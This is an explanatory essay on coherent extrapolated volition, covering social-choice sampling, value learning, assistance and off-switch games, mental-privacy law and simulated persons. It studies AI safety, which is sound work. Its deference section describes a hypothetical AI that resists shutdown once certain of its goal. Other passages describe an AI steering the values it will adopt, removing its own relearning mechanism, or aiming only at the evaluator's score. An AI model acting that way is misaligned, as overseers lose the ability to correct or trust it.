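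Suppose there are 100 participants and five statements, so that each statement represents 20 people. The guarantee, called *balanced justified representation*, is that if at least 20 people would all give the same statement a certain rating or better, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that he or she rates at least that highly. For example, if 20 people would all call the same statement an excellent account of their views, at least one of them must be assigned a statement he or she considers excellent.

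The language model predicts how any participant would rate any statement. It also writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating would be as high as possible. The method adds that statement to the list, sets aside the 20 people who would rate it highest, and repeats the process with the remaining 80.

Fish and colleagues prove that this gives the guarantee if the model does both jobs perfectly. But to write each statement, the model has to process the views of everyone who remains, which is impossible for a large population. If the number of people whose views it can process at once is even slightly smaller than the number each statement represents, no method can give the guarantee. Even if it can process the views of an eighth of the population at once, the number of requests may have to grow exponentially with the population.

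These negative results rely on contrived populations, in which every small set of people has a statement that they like and almost nobody else does. A sample from such a population is misleading, because the model will find statements that please the sample and almost no one else. Real opinions are probably more orderly. The *VC dimension* measures this order. It is the size of the largest group of people in which every possible subgroup has a statement that appeals to its members and not to the others. If opinions vary along three dimensions, such as religious to secular, and people prefer statements close to their own position, the VC dimension is 4.

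If the VC dimension d is finite, a random sample of people is enough for writing the statements. The sample size is proportional to k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where k is the number of statements and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With five statements, three-dimensional opinions and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, this comes to about 12,000 people times a constant that the theorem does not specify. The same sample size is enough for any large population, including all of humanity.

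The method still predicts how every participant would rate each statement, because it has to determine whom each statement represents. The AI therefore doesn't have to consider everyone together, but it still needs some information about each person, which in this case comes from a questionnaire.

The method also does little for rare and intense objections. With five statements, the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a fifth of the population. Covering groups of one in a million would take a million statements, and a sample of k⁴ people for k statements would then be 10²⁴, far more people than exist. At around 300 statements, k⁴ passes eight billion, so sampling no longer reduces the number of people to study. The method also doesn't weigh intensity as CEV would, since it would produce the same list whether the top rating counted as 6 points or 6 million.

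Fish and colleagues tried the method on American views about abortion. They built five statements from the answers of 100 people and showed them to another 100. They then matched these people to the statements in equal groups, and 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was nearly as high, at 78, when the researchers just asked the language model for five representative statements. The trial also dealt with opinions people already held, which CEV would use only as a starting point.

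Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, relax the assumption of a perfect model and show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. If the model can be wrong about a rating by up to one point, a group may end up as much as two points worse off than the original guarantee allows, and no algorithm can improve on that bound. If the model finds statements with only half the support that the best ones would get, a group must be twice as large to be covered. These results still depend on a limit to the model's errors, and current language models come with no such limit. In experiments with drug reviews and a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, their system did better than four simpler methods, although the scores came from the same language model under different instructions, not from people.

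A list of conflicting statements falls short of coherence. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, look for a single statement, using a rule that gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. Roughly, a tenth of the population can block a statement if they all prefer the same nine-tenths of the alternatives to it. Their algorithm finds an approximately acceptable statement from samples of people and of possible statements, and they prove that no algorithm can do so with fewer queries. This is closer to Yudkowsky's wish to listen carefully for a "no". But a group of one in a million could veto only what it considered almost the worst possible outcome, and an approximate method could easily miss its objection.

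Sampling can cover issues as well as people. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) studies decisions based on a sample of person-issue pairs and proves when those decisions generalize to people and issues outside the sample. He also proves results similar to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Even if a good sample gives the AI the right preferences, combining them remains difficult.

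*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents a way to choose a few individuals from a large simulated population to consult on each question, with a guarantee that they represent that population proportionally. This reduces the number of models consulted per question, but someone still has to build the models, and the guarantee applies to the simulated population, which may differ from the real one.

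### Growing up together

All these methods work from preferences that people already have. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) lists matters that such tools leave unexplored, including how participants learn and persuade one another. CEV has to account for these interactions because it depends on what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky wanted the AI to include the social influences that make people kinder and exclude any that people would not want included. He admitted that social interaction is probably too complicated to predict in detail, but thought the same was true of individuals.

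Almost all of the 2,654 people in a random sample would be strangers to each other, which makes the sample an odd basis for this extrapolation. Fred's views might depend on decades of argument with Steve, who is very unlikely to be in the sample too. The AI would have to replace Fred's real companions with typical ones, so it would need a model of how people influence each other, learned from families, schools and whole communities.

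A few people also have far more influence than most. A sample of 2,654 people would probably include nobody like Gandhi, yet someone like him could change what millions of people came to want. The AI could use records to find people who are already famous, but it would have more trouble identifying a ten-year-old who might become that influential.

Interaction also makes sampling less reliable, because the usual margins of error assume that one person's answer is independent of another's. Suppose humanity's discussion of a proposal could go two ways, equally likely, ending with 95 per cent of people in favour or with 65 per cent. The average is 80 per cent, but the true share would fall outside the range of 78 to 82 in both cases. Everyone in the sample lives through the same discussion, so their answers move together, and studying more people does not average out this uncertainty. Scanning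 everyone might help the AI judge which way the discussion would go if that depended on something already settled in people's minds. If it depended on a chance meeting ten years from now, the scans would not help, and the AI would have to leave the question open until people had decided it themselves.

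## Learning about people before having their values

An AI that interviews a sample, searches for hidden objections or scans volunteers acts in the world before it knows what humanity wants. This was the objector's main complaint in the 2010 thread. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard calls it a "chicken-and-egg problem" because an AI has to know human values to be ethical, but only a powerful AI could learn them.

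### The circle

The argument has four premises:

- An AI cannot act on human values until it has learned them.
- Only a powerful AI can learn them.
- Learning them involves doing things that could harm people.
- A powerful AI can do such things safely only if it already acts on human values.

If all four are true, no AI can learn human values safely, because it would need to have them before it started.

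Hibbard compares values with languages to argue that the AI must be a powerful learner. Linguists who wrote down rules for translation never covered all the exceptions, and programs that learned from large samples of real language did better. He expects learning from examples to work better for values too. But this kind of learning doesn't require a superintelligence. Today's language models translate well and can describe much of what people care about, though nobody knows whether they could predict the results of fifty years of reflection.

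The phrase "human values" also means different things in different premises. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) depends on what billions of people would want after long reflection, whereas an interviewer mainly needs to know that people dislike threats, lies and unwanted surgery. If a little knowledge makes an AI safe enough to learn slightly more, it can proceed in steps, as medical students do when they start with procedures that can hardly go wrong. But somebody still has to provide the first step, because, as Yudkowsky wrote in 2004, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He expected programmers to adjust the initial dynamic over years, and the AI to make only obvious improvements to it before attempting a complete rewrite.

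Proceeding in steps also requires an AI that uses its knowledge of people to treat them better. Hibbard (2005) complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that the Singularity Institute did not say what would motivate its AI in the meantime.

### An AI that only watches

Hibbard's solution divides the work between two AIs. The first learns a model of the world, including the people in it, but cannot act. The second uses the finished model to act.

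An AI that only watches would learn too little about how people respond to an AI, so Hibbard adds many separate conversational AIs, each of which talks to one person and cannot communicate with the others. The watching AI studies these conversations, along with how people deal with each other and their surroundings. After a period its designers choose, it reports its model. The acting AI can then show each modeled person a possible future, ask for a rating from 0 to 1, and combine the ratings. It uses people's values as they were when the learning stopped, so that it cannot raise its score by making people easier to please.

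Hibbard proves that the watching AI has no reason to distort its report. It looks for the model that best explains its past observations, allowing for how plausible each model was to begin with, and nothing in the report can change those observations. This is a good argument, but it doesn't cover the conversational AIs, which affect people by talking to them. Hibbard thinks they are safe because none of them learns enough about society to manipulate it. Any one of them could still harm the person it talks to, and he doesn't specify what they should be trying to achieve.

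The division also guards against a problem that *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes. An AI that learns its values may try to influence which values it ends up with. If an AI will adopt whatever goal Fred names in an interview, and it expects to score higher if he asks for something easy, it has a reason to lead him towards an easy answer. An AI that only builds a model gains nothing from either answer. But Hibbard also wants the acting AI to relearn people's values as humanity changes, which brings the problem back. He makes the relearning a fixed part of the design rather than a choice for the AI, and he acknowledges that an AI might try to remove it.

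Hibbard's design needs no brain scans, but it has to learn about everyone before it has their values. He calls the design "very intrusive" and finds it hard to imagine an alternative that isn't. He hopes people would agree to it in exchange for having their values counted.

### Building a limited AI first

Yudkowsky later recommended a different order. He advised on Arbital that a project's first very capable AI should be a *Task AGI*, which carries out particular jobs for its makers, and that the project should leave CEV for its second. The first AI would perform a relatively simple "pivotal act" to remove the immediate danger to humanity. Everyone would have agreed in advance to try CEV afterwards.

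Arbital gives several reasons for waiting. An AI with an open-ended mission of its own is harder to make safe than one that does limited tasks. CEV is also an unusually complicated goal, partly because it refers to itself, and even phrases such as "know more" depend on values. Programmers would probably have to teach an AI to do what they mean before they could tell it to carry out CEV. The AI would therefore first learn the intentions of a few people who can correct it, and then try to learn what humanity would want.

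This is a good answer to the upfront claim. A Task AGI could do important work while researchers spent decades interviewing volunteers, because its makers would supply the judgement it lacked. It would still need to know something about values. If asked to cure a disease, it would have to understand that its makers did not want it to infect people as an experiment. An AI capable of a pivotal act could also do enormous damage if it misunderstood the job or ignored its limits. Staging reduces what the AI must know at the start, but its makers still have to ensure it stays within its instructions.

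In the 2004 essay's own safeguard, a young AI stops or calls a programmer when the extrapolation is too chaotic. This works when the AI can tell that something is wrong. An AI that misreads 15 per cent of people without knowing it would not stop or call anyone, and would grow more confident as it continued.

The rule also comes too late to prevent a harmful inquiry. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that learns to predict people and then predicts that they would not want "a mere machine without an immortal soul" to predict them. He expects the AI to respect their wish, but it would discover the objection only by doing what they object to. That might be a minor wrong if the AI had learned from published books, but a serious one if it had scanned their brains. The AI therefore needs a rule about how it may investigate people as well as one about when to stop extrapolating.

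### An AI that is unsure of its goal

Another reply is to make the AI uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to be careful. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) restates three principles proposed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and it can learn about them from people's choices.

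*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) turns this idea into a game, now known as an *assistance game*. A human and a robot share a reward function, but only the human knows what it rewards. Both know the possible reward functions and the initial probability of each. Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it.

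Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the advantage with a babysitting robot programmed to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the children's mother is barricading the door and screaming at the robot to stop. A robot with a fixed instruction would keep trying to leave, while one playing an assistance game would treat her screams as evidence that she didn't want the children to go.

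*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the idea to a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 worth of harm. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always recognises a bad plan, letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human decides wrongly one time in ten, it is worth

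0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5

The robot therefore does best by leaving the decision to the human, as long as the human is reasonably reliable. In this example, it would stop deferring if the human were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time.

### When it has nothing left to learn

The robot's willingness to defer depends on its uncertainty. Suppose it studies the human for a year and becomes 95 per cent sure that the plan is good. Acting is now worth 9, while deferring to the same slightly unreliable human is worth 8.5, so it acts without permission. This is fine if the robot has learned correctly, but if it misunderstood the human from the beginning, nobody can stop it.

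Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. In Astral Codex Ten's example, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to switch it off, and point out that it doesn't yet know the colour. It asks them, they say red, and it no longer has any reason to listen. A more far-sighted AI would resist before getting the answer. It would see that, by its own standard, staying on, learning the colour later and then pursuing its goal would be better than letting people take over.

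Making the AI believe that it can never learn what people want doesn't solve this, because the AI would then have no reason to pay attention to them and would act on its average guess.

Russell replied that the paperclip AI had become certain of something terrible, which could happen only if its initial probabilities had ruled out the truth. An AI that started with a wide range of possibilities would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when more evidence no longer seems worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain. He believes that an AI using any learning rule people currently know how to write would still be far from human values when it stopped. Astral Codex Ten concludes that they disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

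Yudkowsky's worry is serious for CEV because it involves normative assumptions. If the AI's learning rule wrongly treats Fred's grudge against Steve as one of Fred's values, further observation will teach the AI more about the grudge without revealing the mistake. Scanning everyone first would make this worse, because it would remove much of the uncertainty that gave the AI a reason to defer to people and let them interrupt it, while leaving the mistaken rule in place.

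Russell also considered an AI that plans only to keep observing. He saw no problem with letting it continue if observation is guaranteed to be harmless. If observation might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources, the usual argument applies and the AI should let people decide. Russell's AI would therefore ask before scanning a brain, which would not count as harmless, although reading a library might.

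Assistance games have become much larger since 2016. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments typically had about ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has roughly 10^400. But someone still has to give the robot its starting probabilities for the possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also assumes that both players know these probabilities.

CEV involves billions of people, some of whom may try to mislead the AI. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) examines a game in which several people first make choices that show what they like, and a robot then tries to maximise their total reward. The paper looks at how far having to live with a bad choice discourages people from exaggerating their preferences to get more of what they want. If Fred has to eat whatever he picks, he will have a bad dinner if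 he pretends to love a dish he dislikes. Exaggerating in an interview has no such consequence, which is one possible reason for an AI to scan people.

### Asking before scanning

An uncertain AI would ask people before scanning if asking lowered its expected loss. Suppose that misreading what people want causes a loss of 100. An AI that relies on existing records has a 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, so its expected loss is 10. Asking people adds a loss of 1 but reduces the chance of a mistake to 3 per cent, so the total expected loss is 4.

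Scanning people reduces the chance of error to 1 per cent, but does 50 worth of harm if they object. If the AI thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they will, its expected loss from scanning at once is

0.01 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 11

It could instead ask first and scan only if people welcome it. It would always pay 1 for asking. There is an 80 per cent chance that it could then scan, with an expected loss of 1 from error, and a 20 per cent chance that it would have to rely on their answers, with an expected loss of 3:

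1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.4

This is the best of the four plans, and the AI would choose it without any special rule about consent. The result changes if the AI thinks objections are very unlikely:

| Plan | Expected loss if the AI thinks objection is 20% likely | Expected loss if the AI thinks objection is 1% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Use existing records only | 10 | 10 |
| Ask, and never scan | 4 | 4 |
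| Scan at once | 11 | 1.5 |
| Ask first, scan only if welcome | 2.4 | 2.02 |

With these numbers, the AI asks first only if it puts the chance of objection above about 2 per cent. If it believes the chance is 1 per cent when it is really 20 per cent, it will scan at once and incur an expected loss of 11 instead of 2.4. It would also scan at once if it had the right chance but put the harm of scanning someone against their will at 5 rather than 50. Uncertainty therefore makes the AI careful only if it already knows roughly what people mind and how much.

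Programmers could forbid the AI to scan anyone without permission, regardless of its calculations. That would be sensible, and there may be a moral duty to ask even when asking has a higher expected loss. The AI would still have to understand what counts as permission, or it might accept a signature from someone who had no idea what the scan would reveal.

### Evidence that needs no action

An AI can get a fair idea of what people mind without doing anything to them. Rohin Shah and colleagues describe one way in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). A robot enters a room where somebody has been living for a while and finds an unbroken vase in the middle of the shortest path to the door. Someone who didn't care about the vase would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot infers that it should walk around the vase.

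For each set of preferences the resident might have, the method estimates how likely someone with those preferences would be to leave the room in its current state. It then raises the probability of the preferences that make that state likely. Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds. The robot has to know how the room works, including that vases break, and roughly how long the resident has been there. It also has to assume that the resident usually acts on their preferences, which is a normative assumption. If the resident could never have reached the vase, the robot learns nothing about their preferences from finding it unbroken.

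The real world contains plenty of evidence of this kind about intrusion. People lock their doors, seal their letters and pass laws against experimenting on patients without their consent. This effort would be hard to explain if hardly anyone minded intrusion. But the AI can't infer from the absence of nanoscale brain scanning whether people would welcome it, because nobody has been able to do it.

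Written records fill some of this gap. A language model initially learns by predicting text that people have already written, and its predictions cannot change that text. It resembles Hibbard's watching AI in this respect, but training it doesn't require watching everyone. Current models can explain why many people would object to a secret brain scan, even though no such scans exist. An AI with this knowledge would put the chance of objection far above 2 per cent, so in the example it would ask first.

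The circle is therefore much weaker as an argument about information. An AI can learn from existing records that it should be careful, learn more by talking to people, and consider scanning only volunteers. It may still underestimate unusual objections, especially from people who write little. That is a reason to ask a wide range of people before doing anything irreversible, but not a reason to scan everyone first.

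### Knowing and caring

An AI could learn a great deal about human values without acting on them, just as a burglar may know exactly what his victims would mind and still rob them. People have argued for twenty years about whether the AI's knowledge would be any help.

An early version of the dispute was about Yudkowsky's example of an AI that makes tiny smiley faces. Hibbard objected in 2005 that the example required a superintelligence to be worse than ordinary people at telling humans from dolls and drawings. He also thought Yudkowsky was inconsistent, because CEV was supposed to respond when humanity screamed. Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell the difference, but if its training had made smiley faces its goal, it might make them anyway, knowing they were not happy people.

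Hibbard later described a similar danger in his own 2001 proposal to reward AI for signs of happiness in people's faces, voices and bodies. In his 2015 book, he accepts that such an AI might alter people so that they show more of these signs. It could do this even if it recognised human faces as well as anyone.

The philosopher Steve Petersen is more hopeful. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he argues that programmers could not write a complicated goal into a superintelligence in advance, so it would have to learn its goal, which means reasoning about it. He thinks this reasoning could lead it to take ethics into account.

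Petersen first has to explain how an agent can learn its ultimate goal. If an AI replaces its goal because the new one is better by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. He answers that an agent can make a vague goal more precise by looking for the version that fits best with its other goals and beliefs. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or whether something too small to hold paper is a paperclip. If paperclips have to be useful, the AI has a reason to keep some paper and some people who use paperclips.

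This shows that an AI's knowledge can affect its goals, but not that the result would be good for us. Petersen acknowledges the objection that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be consistent. He replies that consistency requires more than it seems to. Someone who never cared about pain on future Tuesdays would book a painful operation for a Tuesday, then try to cancel it when the day came. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future self, but a further argument is needed to show that it must also care about Fred.

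Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether replacing a list of values with a method for learning them is progress. Russell compared it to writing a program that calculates square roots instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct method would be progress, and probably much simpler than a full description of human values. But he said that developers who train an AI by rewarding what a camera shows don't know how to make it pursue real paperclips. Even if the AI understands paperclips perfectly, it might still aim only to make the camera show them.

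Language models have made it more plausible that an AI could supply the description of human values itself. This is progress because people can question the AI about its description and correct some of the mistakes before it does anything important. They still have to make it act on the description when its training has rewarded something else. An AI that cared only about its score might study people thoroughly to learn what its evaluators reward. Scanning everyone's brain would give it better information, but no reason to use that information for their benefit.

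## Privacy and simulated persons

An AI could learn what people want without scanning anyone's brain and still do serious harm. It might discover things that people had chosen to keep private. It might also create people, because a sufficiently detailed model of a person could be conscious and suffer.

### Ana's secret

*Mental privacy* (Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, 2025) defines the term as the protection of a person's mental activity. This could mean protecting people from certain methods, such as brain recording, or from anyone finding out what they think.

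Suppose Ana lives in a devout village and has stopped believing in God, but has told nobody. One AI scans her brain without her permission and discovers this. Another works it out from public records, which show that she has stopped signing the parish's petitions and now reviews different books and gives to different charities. Both AIs are right and equally confident, and neither tells anyone.

On one view, only the scan wrongs Ana, because the second AI did only what a perceptive neighbour might have done. She decides what to sign and publish, and she could have kept up appearances, but she can't control what her neurons do while a machine records them. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, a review, reports the argument that extracting brain data bypasses the control people use to withhold information, and that the data can include things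 they never act on, such as inner speech.

On the other view, both AIs wrong her. Ana wanted nobody to know, and the second AI has as much information as the first. She chose to make each record public, but she had no idea that together they would reveal what she wanted to hide, so her control over them did not protect her. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi 2026) similarly compares two ways of producing a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable, one based on signals from a wearable brain sensor and the other on the applicant's writing and old online posts. If the scores are equally accurate and the employer uses them in the same way, the applicant faces much the same problem.

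Each view seems partly right. If an AI scanned Ana by force and the recording turned out to be unreadable, it would still have wronged her, though it learned nothing. A neighbour who learned the truth about her by accident and kept quiet would have done little or nothing wrong. But if the neighbour had spent a year compiling a file on Ana's beliefs, she would have good reason to object, even if every source was public. The second AI is more like the neighbour with the file. So both AIs seem to wrong Ana, and the one that scans her also wrongs her through the scan itself.

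Present systems are much less accurate than the ones in this example. Horiuchi cites a study in which language models estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own reports, so they accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation. Wrong guesses can also do harm, such as if Ana still believed in God and her neighbours heard that she didn't.

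A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes, but it would expose more private information. If it could learn as much about Fred from his behaviour as from his brain, it would know that he hates Steve even without scanning him.

Restricting what the AI looks for could limit the damage. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) recommends that designers of devices linking brains to computers collect as little data as necessary and restrict inferences that the task does not require. An AI working on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could similarly ignore people's passwords and most of their embarrassing memories. But it could not always ignore something like Ana's loss of faith, which may affect what she would want after reflection. Studying a sample would expose fewer people, but searching for rare objections would lead the AI to subjects that people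 often keep private, such as illness and religion.

### What the law covers

Most neural data laws protect Ana from being scanned but not from inferences drawn from her ordinary records. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste report that the amendment led to a unanimous 2023 Supreme Court ruling ordering a company to delete a customer's neural data. The company, Emotiv, sells headsets that record brain activity, so the case did not test inference from ordinary records. Horiuchi reads the amendment itself as focused on brain activity.

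In the United States, Colorado's definition of neural data depends on measurements of the nervous system that a device can process. California's definition expressly excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of research on reconstructing mental images from brain activity, Colorado's law took effect in August 2024 and California's in January 2025. By June 2025, Montana had also added neural data to its privacy law, and several other states were considering similar bills. Montana's law is also based on neurotechnology, so Ana's petitions and book reviews would presumably fall outside it. Horiuchi's August 2026 comparison still describes the Colorado and California definitions as tied to measurements of the nervous system.

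UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took a broader approach in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025. According to a brochure from UNESCO's national commissions, the recommendation also covers non-neural data that can be used to infer mental states, such as eye movements, heart rate variability and how well the skin conducts electricity. Ana's public records differ from these bodily measurements, but the general wording seems to include them. Under the recommendation, governments should require explicit permission or a legal basis for collecting and processing such data. The recommendation is not legally binding, however, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.

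| Rule | Legally binding? | Does it cover data from a brain scan? | Does it cover inference from ordinary records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| Colorado's neural-data rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's neural-data rule | Yes | Yes | No, it expressly excludes this |
| Montana's neural-data rule | Yes | Yes | Presumably not |
| UNESCO's recommendation | No | Yes | Yes, if the records allow inferences about mental states |

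Ana may still have some protection under other laws. The European Union's general data protection law covers many kinds of personal data, and its AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes.

Horiuchi objects that if a rule applies only to brain data, an organisation can avoid it by switching to text or behaviour. He proposes a common rule for any case where technology produces a claim about an identifiable person's mind and somebody treats the claim as evidence. The rule would apply even if the claim was false and nobody had acted on it. Brain recording could bring extra duties, for example if it was invasive or the device also altered brain activity. The rule would cover an AI's model of Ana's mind however the AI had built it, but not an estimate that 80 per cent of humanity wants something, as long as nobody could link that estimate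 to a particular person.

### How a model could become a person

CEV may require the AI to predict what Fred would think after fifty years of reflection. What he reads in the first year might affect whom he befriends in the second, and those friends might change which arguments he takes seriously in the tenth. A rule based on his past behaviour could become inaccurate once he had changed enough. The AI might then have to work through his reasoning step by step, including his doubts and regrets.

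In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky compares predicting people with predicting planets. Early astronomers used systems of circles that did not much resemble the solar system. Later astronomers made much better predictions by simulating simplified planets moment by moment under the laws of gravity. Similarly, the most accurate way to predict a person may be to run a model that works like the person's mind. If you asked such a model of Yudkowsky whether it was conscious, it would say yes, for much the same reasons he does.

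Some predictions don't need this much detail. You can tell that a marble dropped into a bowl will settle at the bottom, even if you don't trace its path. Similarly, if almost any course of reflection would lead Fred to oppose torture, the AI can predict his view without simulating any of them. CEV is meant to act mainly on questions where people's volitions converge, and to leave options open on the others. This reduces the need for detailed models, but the AI still has to find out where volitions converge, and simulating many courses of reflection may be the most reliable way to do that.

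A *simulated person* is a model of a human so detailed that it may be conscious and have moral claims. It need not be an exact copy of anyone. In *Mindcrime*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that models an unhappy person named Fred by considering thousands or millions of hypotheses about him. If the models are conscious, they may suffer while they run, and the AI may be killing them when it discards those that don't fit new evidence.

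Nick Bostrom calls moral harm inside an AI's own computations *mind crime*. An AI could commit it while treating everyone outside the computer well. Consciousness may not be the only basis for moral status. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) allows that digital minds might have moral status because of sentience, sapience or something else.

### Predicting people without creating them

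The fifth question in the 2004 essay on CEV is what happens if the AI can't model people without creating new ones. Yudkowsky answered that he could imagine people, at least roughly, without creating anyone. An AI might do the same with greater skill.

*Mental Models Of People Can Be People* disputes the comparison with imagination. Its author used to write fiction by thinking about a character's personality, beliefs and situation, then waiting to see what the character would do. The post argues that some of these mental models are detailed enough to be people. This seems doubtful for most characters, who have no childhood memories until the writer invents some. But if a model gradually becomes a person as its detail increases, the harmlessness of human imagination doesn't show that a superintelligence's imagination would be harmless too.

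Yudkowsky accepted that a ban on sentient models might limit how accurately the AI could predict individuals, though perhaps not the population as a whole. He was more worried that the ban would bias the results. If non-sentient models were good at predicting how people respond to arguments but bad at predicting how grief changes them, the AI would misjudge what bereaved people would want. Studying more of them would not help, because the AI would make the same mistake about each one.

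The ban might also prevent the AI from extrapolating people's answers to certain moral questions. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the question of what counts as a sentient simulation. To find out what humanity would decide after long reflection, the AI might have to run models whose sentience is in doubt, so somebody would first have to give it a provisional answer. Yudkowsky had no solution and told readers to ask him again in a year.

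He later proposed a *nonperson predicate*, a test that identifies computations that are definitely not people. It returns either "not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of programs that are not people, but it must never return "not a person" for a person.

A test that always returned "don't know" would be perfectly safe, but the AI could not run anything. The difficulty is to find a test that approves models good enough to be useful. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no such test, and *Mindcrime* gives several reasons why one may be hard to find:

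- People disagree deeply about which programs would be conscious.
- Approving a whole class of programs is risky if the class is flexible enough to carry out any computation. Even a simulation of gravity could contain a computer made of moving bodies, and that computer could run a person.
- If the test blocks the most effective way of modelling people, the AI will look for the next best one, which may create a person in a form that the designers did not foresee.

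One reader asked why programmers had to solve this problem instead of leaving it to the AI. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious in the process. The problem is circular in the same way as value learning, where an AI needs human values before it can safely learn them. Programmers could begin with a very strict test and relax it as they learned more, but they would need a reason to think the first version was strict enough.

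Other readers suggested that the AI could reason about a forbidden model without running it. You can know that a game of chess must end in a win or a draw without playing it. Similarly, the AI might prove general facts about how Fred would reflect without going through his thoughts. This could help with broad questions, but reasoning about detailed ones might come to resemble a simulation, so it would have to pass the test too.

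*Mindcrime* also suggests building AIs that do not model minds in detail. This might work for a Task AGI, an AI that carries out limited jobs for its makers, if the job mostly involved machines or chemistry. Detailed models of minds are harder to avoid for an AI carrying out CEV, because its job is to work out what people would think. It could still use rough models for emergency aid and leave harder questions to living people, who can reflect on them without creating simulated persons.

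### Whether a simulation could be conscious

People mainly disagree about whether running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Those who think it is, often called computationalists, argue that neurons matter because of what they do. If a computer reproduced everything relevant that happened when Fred felt ashamed, the simulated Fred would feel ashamed too. He would also talk about his feelings for the same kinds of reasons as the real Fred, so it would be strange to believe one and not the other.

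Opponents of the idea that a simulated person could be conscious think that consciousness depends on something physical or biological that a simulation only describes. They compare it to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anybody wet. But a simulated calculator does add numbers, so the comparison holds only if minds are more like weather than like arithmetic, which is what the two sides disagree about.

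Another objection is that there may be no fact about which computation a physical object is performing. *On the moral patiency of non-sentient beings (part 1)* quotes Michael Edward Johnson's example of shaking a bag of popcorn. A sufficiently contrived interpretation could match the popcorn's movements to the steps of a program that simulates torture, while other interpretations would match them to something harmless. Johnson argues that if the computation depends on the interpretation, computationalists can't say clearly whether anyone suffered.

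This is a serious problem for a complete theory, but popcorn differs from a working model of Fred. To interpret the popcorn as torture, somebody would have to work out the torture program and then match each movement to it. If they shook the bag differently, the match would fail. A working model of Fred would respond to a new argument roughly as Fred would, without anyone working out the response beforehand. Computationalists can require this kind of reliable response, but they still have to explain how much of it is enough.

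Yudkowsky also considers whether a model could avoid being conscious by leaving some details uncertain or abstract. He replies that the abstract parts still interact inside the computer, and that nobody knows whether this determines if the model is conscious. A rough statistical summary of Fred's opinions is very unlikely to be conscious, while a working copy of his whole brain is much more likely to be. The AI's models could fall anywhere between these, and there is no agreed theory of where the risk begins.

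### How many simulated lives

The risk grows with the number of people the AI simulates. If it simulated fifty years for each of the 8.2 billion people alive, one run would contain

50 × 8.2 billion = 410 billion person-years.

If it simulated only the 2,654 people in the opinion-poll example, one run would contain

50 × 2,654 = 132,700 person-years.

This is about three million times less, but still roughly 1,660 eighty-year lifetimes. Those people would also need companions, since CEV extrapolates how people would grow up together. If the AI gave each person 100 companions and modelled them in the same detail, the total would rise to about 13.4 million person-years.

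One run would probably not be enough, because the AI has to estimate spread, or how differently people's volitions could turn out. A thousand runs would contain about 133 million person-years for the original sample and 410 trillion for all humanity.

Even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that the models were conscious, a single run of all humanity would contain an expected 4.1 billion conscious person-years, compared with 1,327 for the sample. An accurate extrapolation would have to include grief, fear and painful discoveries, though the simulated lives need not all be miserable. The AI would also have to decide what to do with the models when it had finished.

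Avoiding brain scans does not remove the risk of creating simulated persons, because that risk depends on how detailed the AI's models are. An AI could scan Fred's whole brain and use the recording only to estimate how much he dislikes risk. That might violate his mental privacy, but it would not create anyone. Another AI could read only Fred's letters and invent plausible memories and feelings to fill the gaps. If it ran the result as a working mind, it might create a person other than Fred.

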